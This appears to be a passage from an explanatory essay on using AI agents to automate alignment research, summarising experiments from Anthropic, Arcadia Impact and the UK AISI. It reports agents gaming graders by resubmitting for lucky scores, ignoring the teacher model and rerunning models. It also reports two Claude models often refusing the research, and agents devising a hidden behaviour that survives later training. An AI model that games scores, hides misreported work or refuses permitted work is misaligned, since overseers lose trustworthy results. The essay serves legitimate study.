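In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The agents took five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (0.94) and less well on coding (0.47). But it made no statistically significant difference when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. The team disqualified such entries.

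That August, Chen and colleagues ran a broader experiment in which AI agents reduced ten alignment failures. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and trying each one on a small model for about half an hour. Each method's score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method scored zero if any one benchmark did not improve. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

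The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best idea from the 28 human researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The shortage of research leaders that worries Kidd may therefore matter less than it seems for problems with a good score to aim at.

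The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so the 65 percent probably overstates the improvement.

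A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed across the study. In two-thirds of those cases, an agent reran the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

Lucky scores caused more trouble at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs there. In the worst, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude, and other AI models graded the post. The agents found that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they submitted it over and over. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. When the researchers asked them to try something new, the agents made small edits and went back to resubmitting. The instruction to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this.

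In Arcadia's best run, the agents accidentally reached the top score almost immediately. With no higher score to reach, they invented harder tests and found a way to give a model a hidden behavior that survives later training. In the remaining run, the researcher in charge thought everything had gone well and didn't notice that one agent had made more than ten submissions in the hope of a lucky score.

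Agents might also sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed cases, but two Claude models often refused to do the research.

### Can anyone check an alignment result as they check a proof?

A benchmark score is easy to check, but it matters more whether a new model will behave well when people rely on it, and nobody has stated that in a form a computer could verify. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. They think important fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in research on making AI more capable, and that people's judgment on some of them is systematically wrong.

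The main worry is that honest, hardworking agents could produce a convincing but mistaken safety case. Agents learn from human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers don't notice. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten experiments each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. But if all ten are worthless without an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance is at least 5 percent, no matter how many more experiments rely on the same assumption.

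When people can't judge a piece of research directly, they can examine how the AI that produced it works and behaves. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) suggests studying how AIs behave on tasks that people can check, to predict how they will behave on tasks that people can't. The o3 experiments show why this is hard, since a model that has learned to please its grader may do good work only where it expects a grader to notice. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually be used to train agents to judge fuzzy work. That would turn some fuzzy tasks into crisp ones, but someone would first have to show that the agents' judgment was sound.

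### Does the danger speed up too?

The same agents can also work on making AI more capable. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that they will find this easier than alignment research because the feedback is safer. A company that wants an AI to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then real money, and see how much it earns, but it can't test whether a superintelligence is aligned by releasing it and trying again after a catastrophe.

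In Soares's example, AGI is 26 years away and the alignment chains take 25, which leaves a year to spare. Suppose AI makes the thinking ten times faster, but half of the work on each side is experiments that can't be sped up. AGI then arrives after 14.3 years and alignment is ready after 13.75, so the margin shrinks to between six and seven months. If experiments are instead 40 percent of the work on AGI and 60 percent of the work on alignment, AGI arrives after about 12 years and alignment takes 16.

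Nobody knows the real percentages. DeepMind's October report suggests that capability work also has many slow steps, but Chen and colleagues still expect alignment to improve more slowly. Their agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each needed only half an hour of training, but some serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. If each test took two days, the same five agents on the same hardware would test only five methods in that time.

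Critics of the note doubt that the difference is so large. One reader points out that AI has improved quickly but in small steps, so each new model may be similar enough to the last for earlier alignment results to carry over. If the steps stay small, researchers could learn from failures that are still small enough to survive.

A company can also choose how to divide its AI labor. When OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its argument over chips, it still had about 25 people who could think and write. A team made up mostly of AI agents would lose most of its researchers along with its chips.
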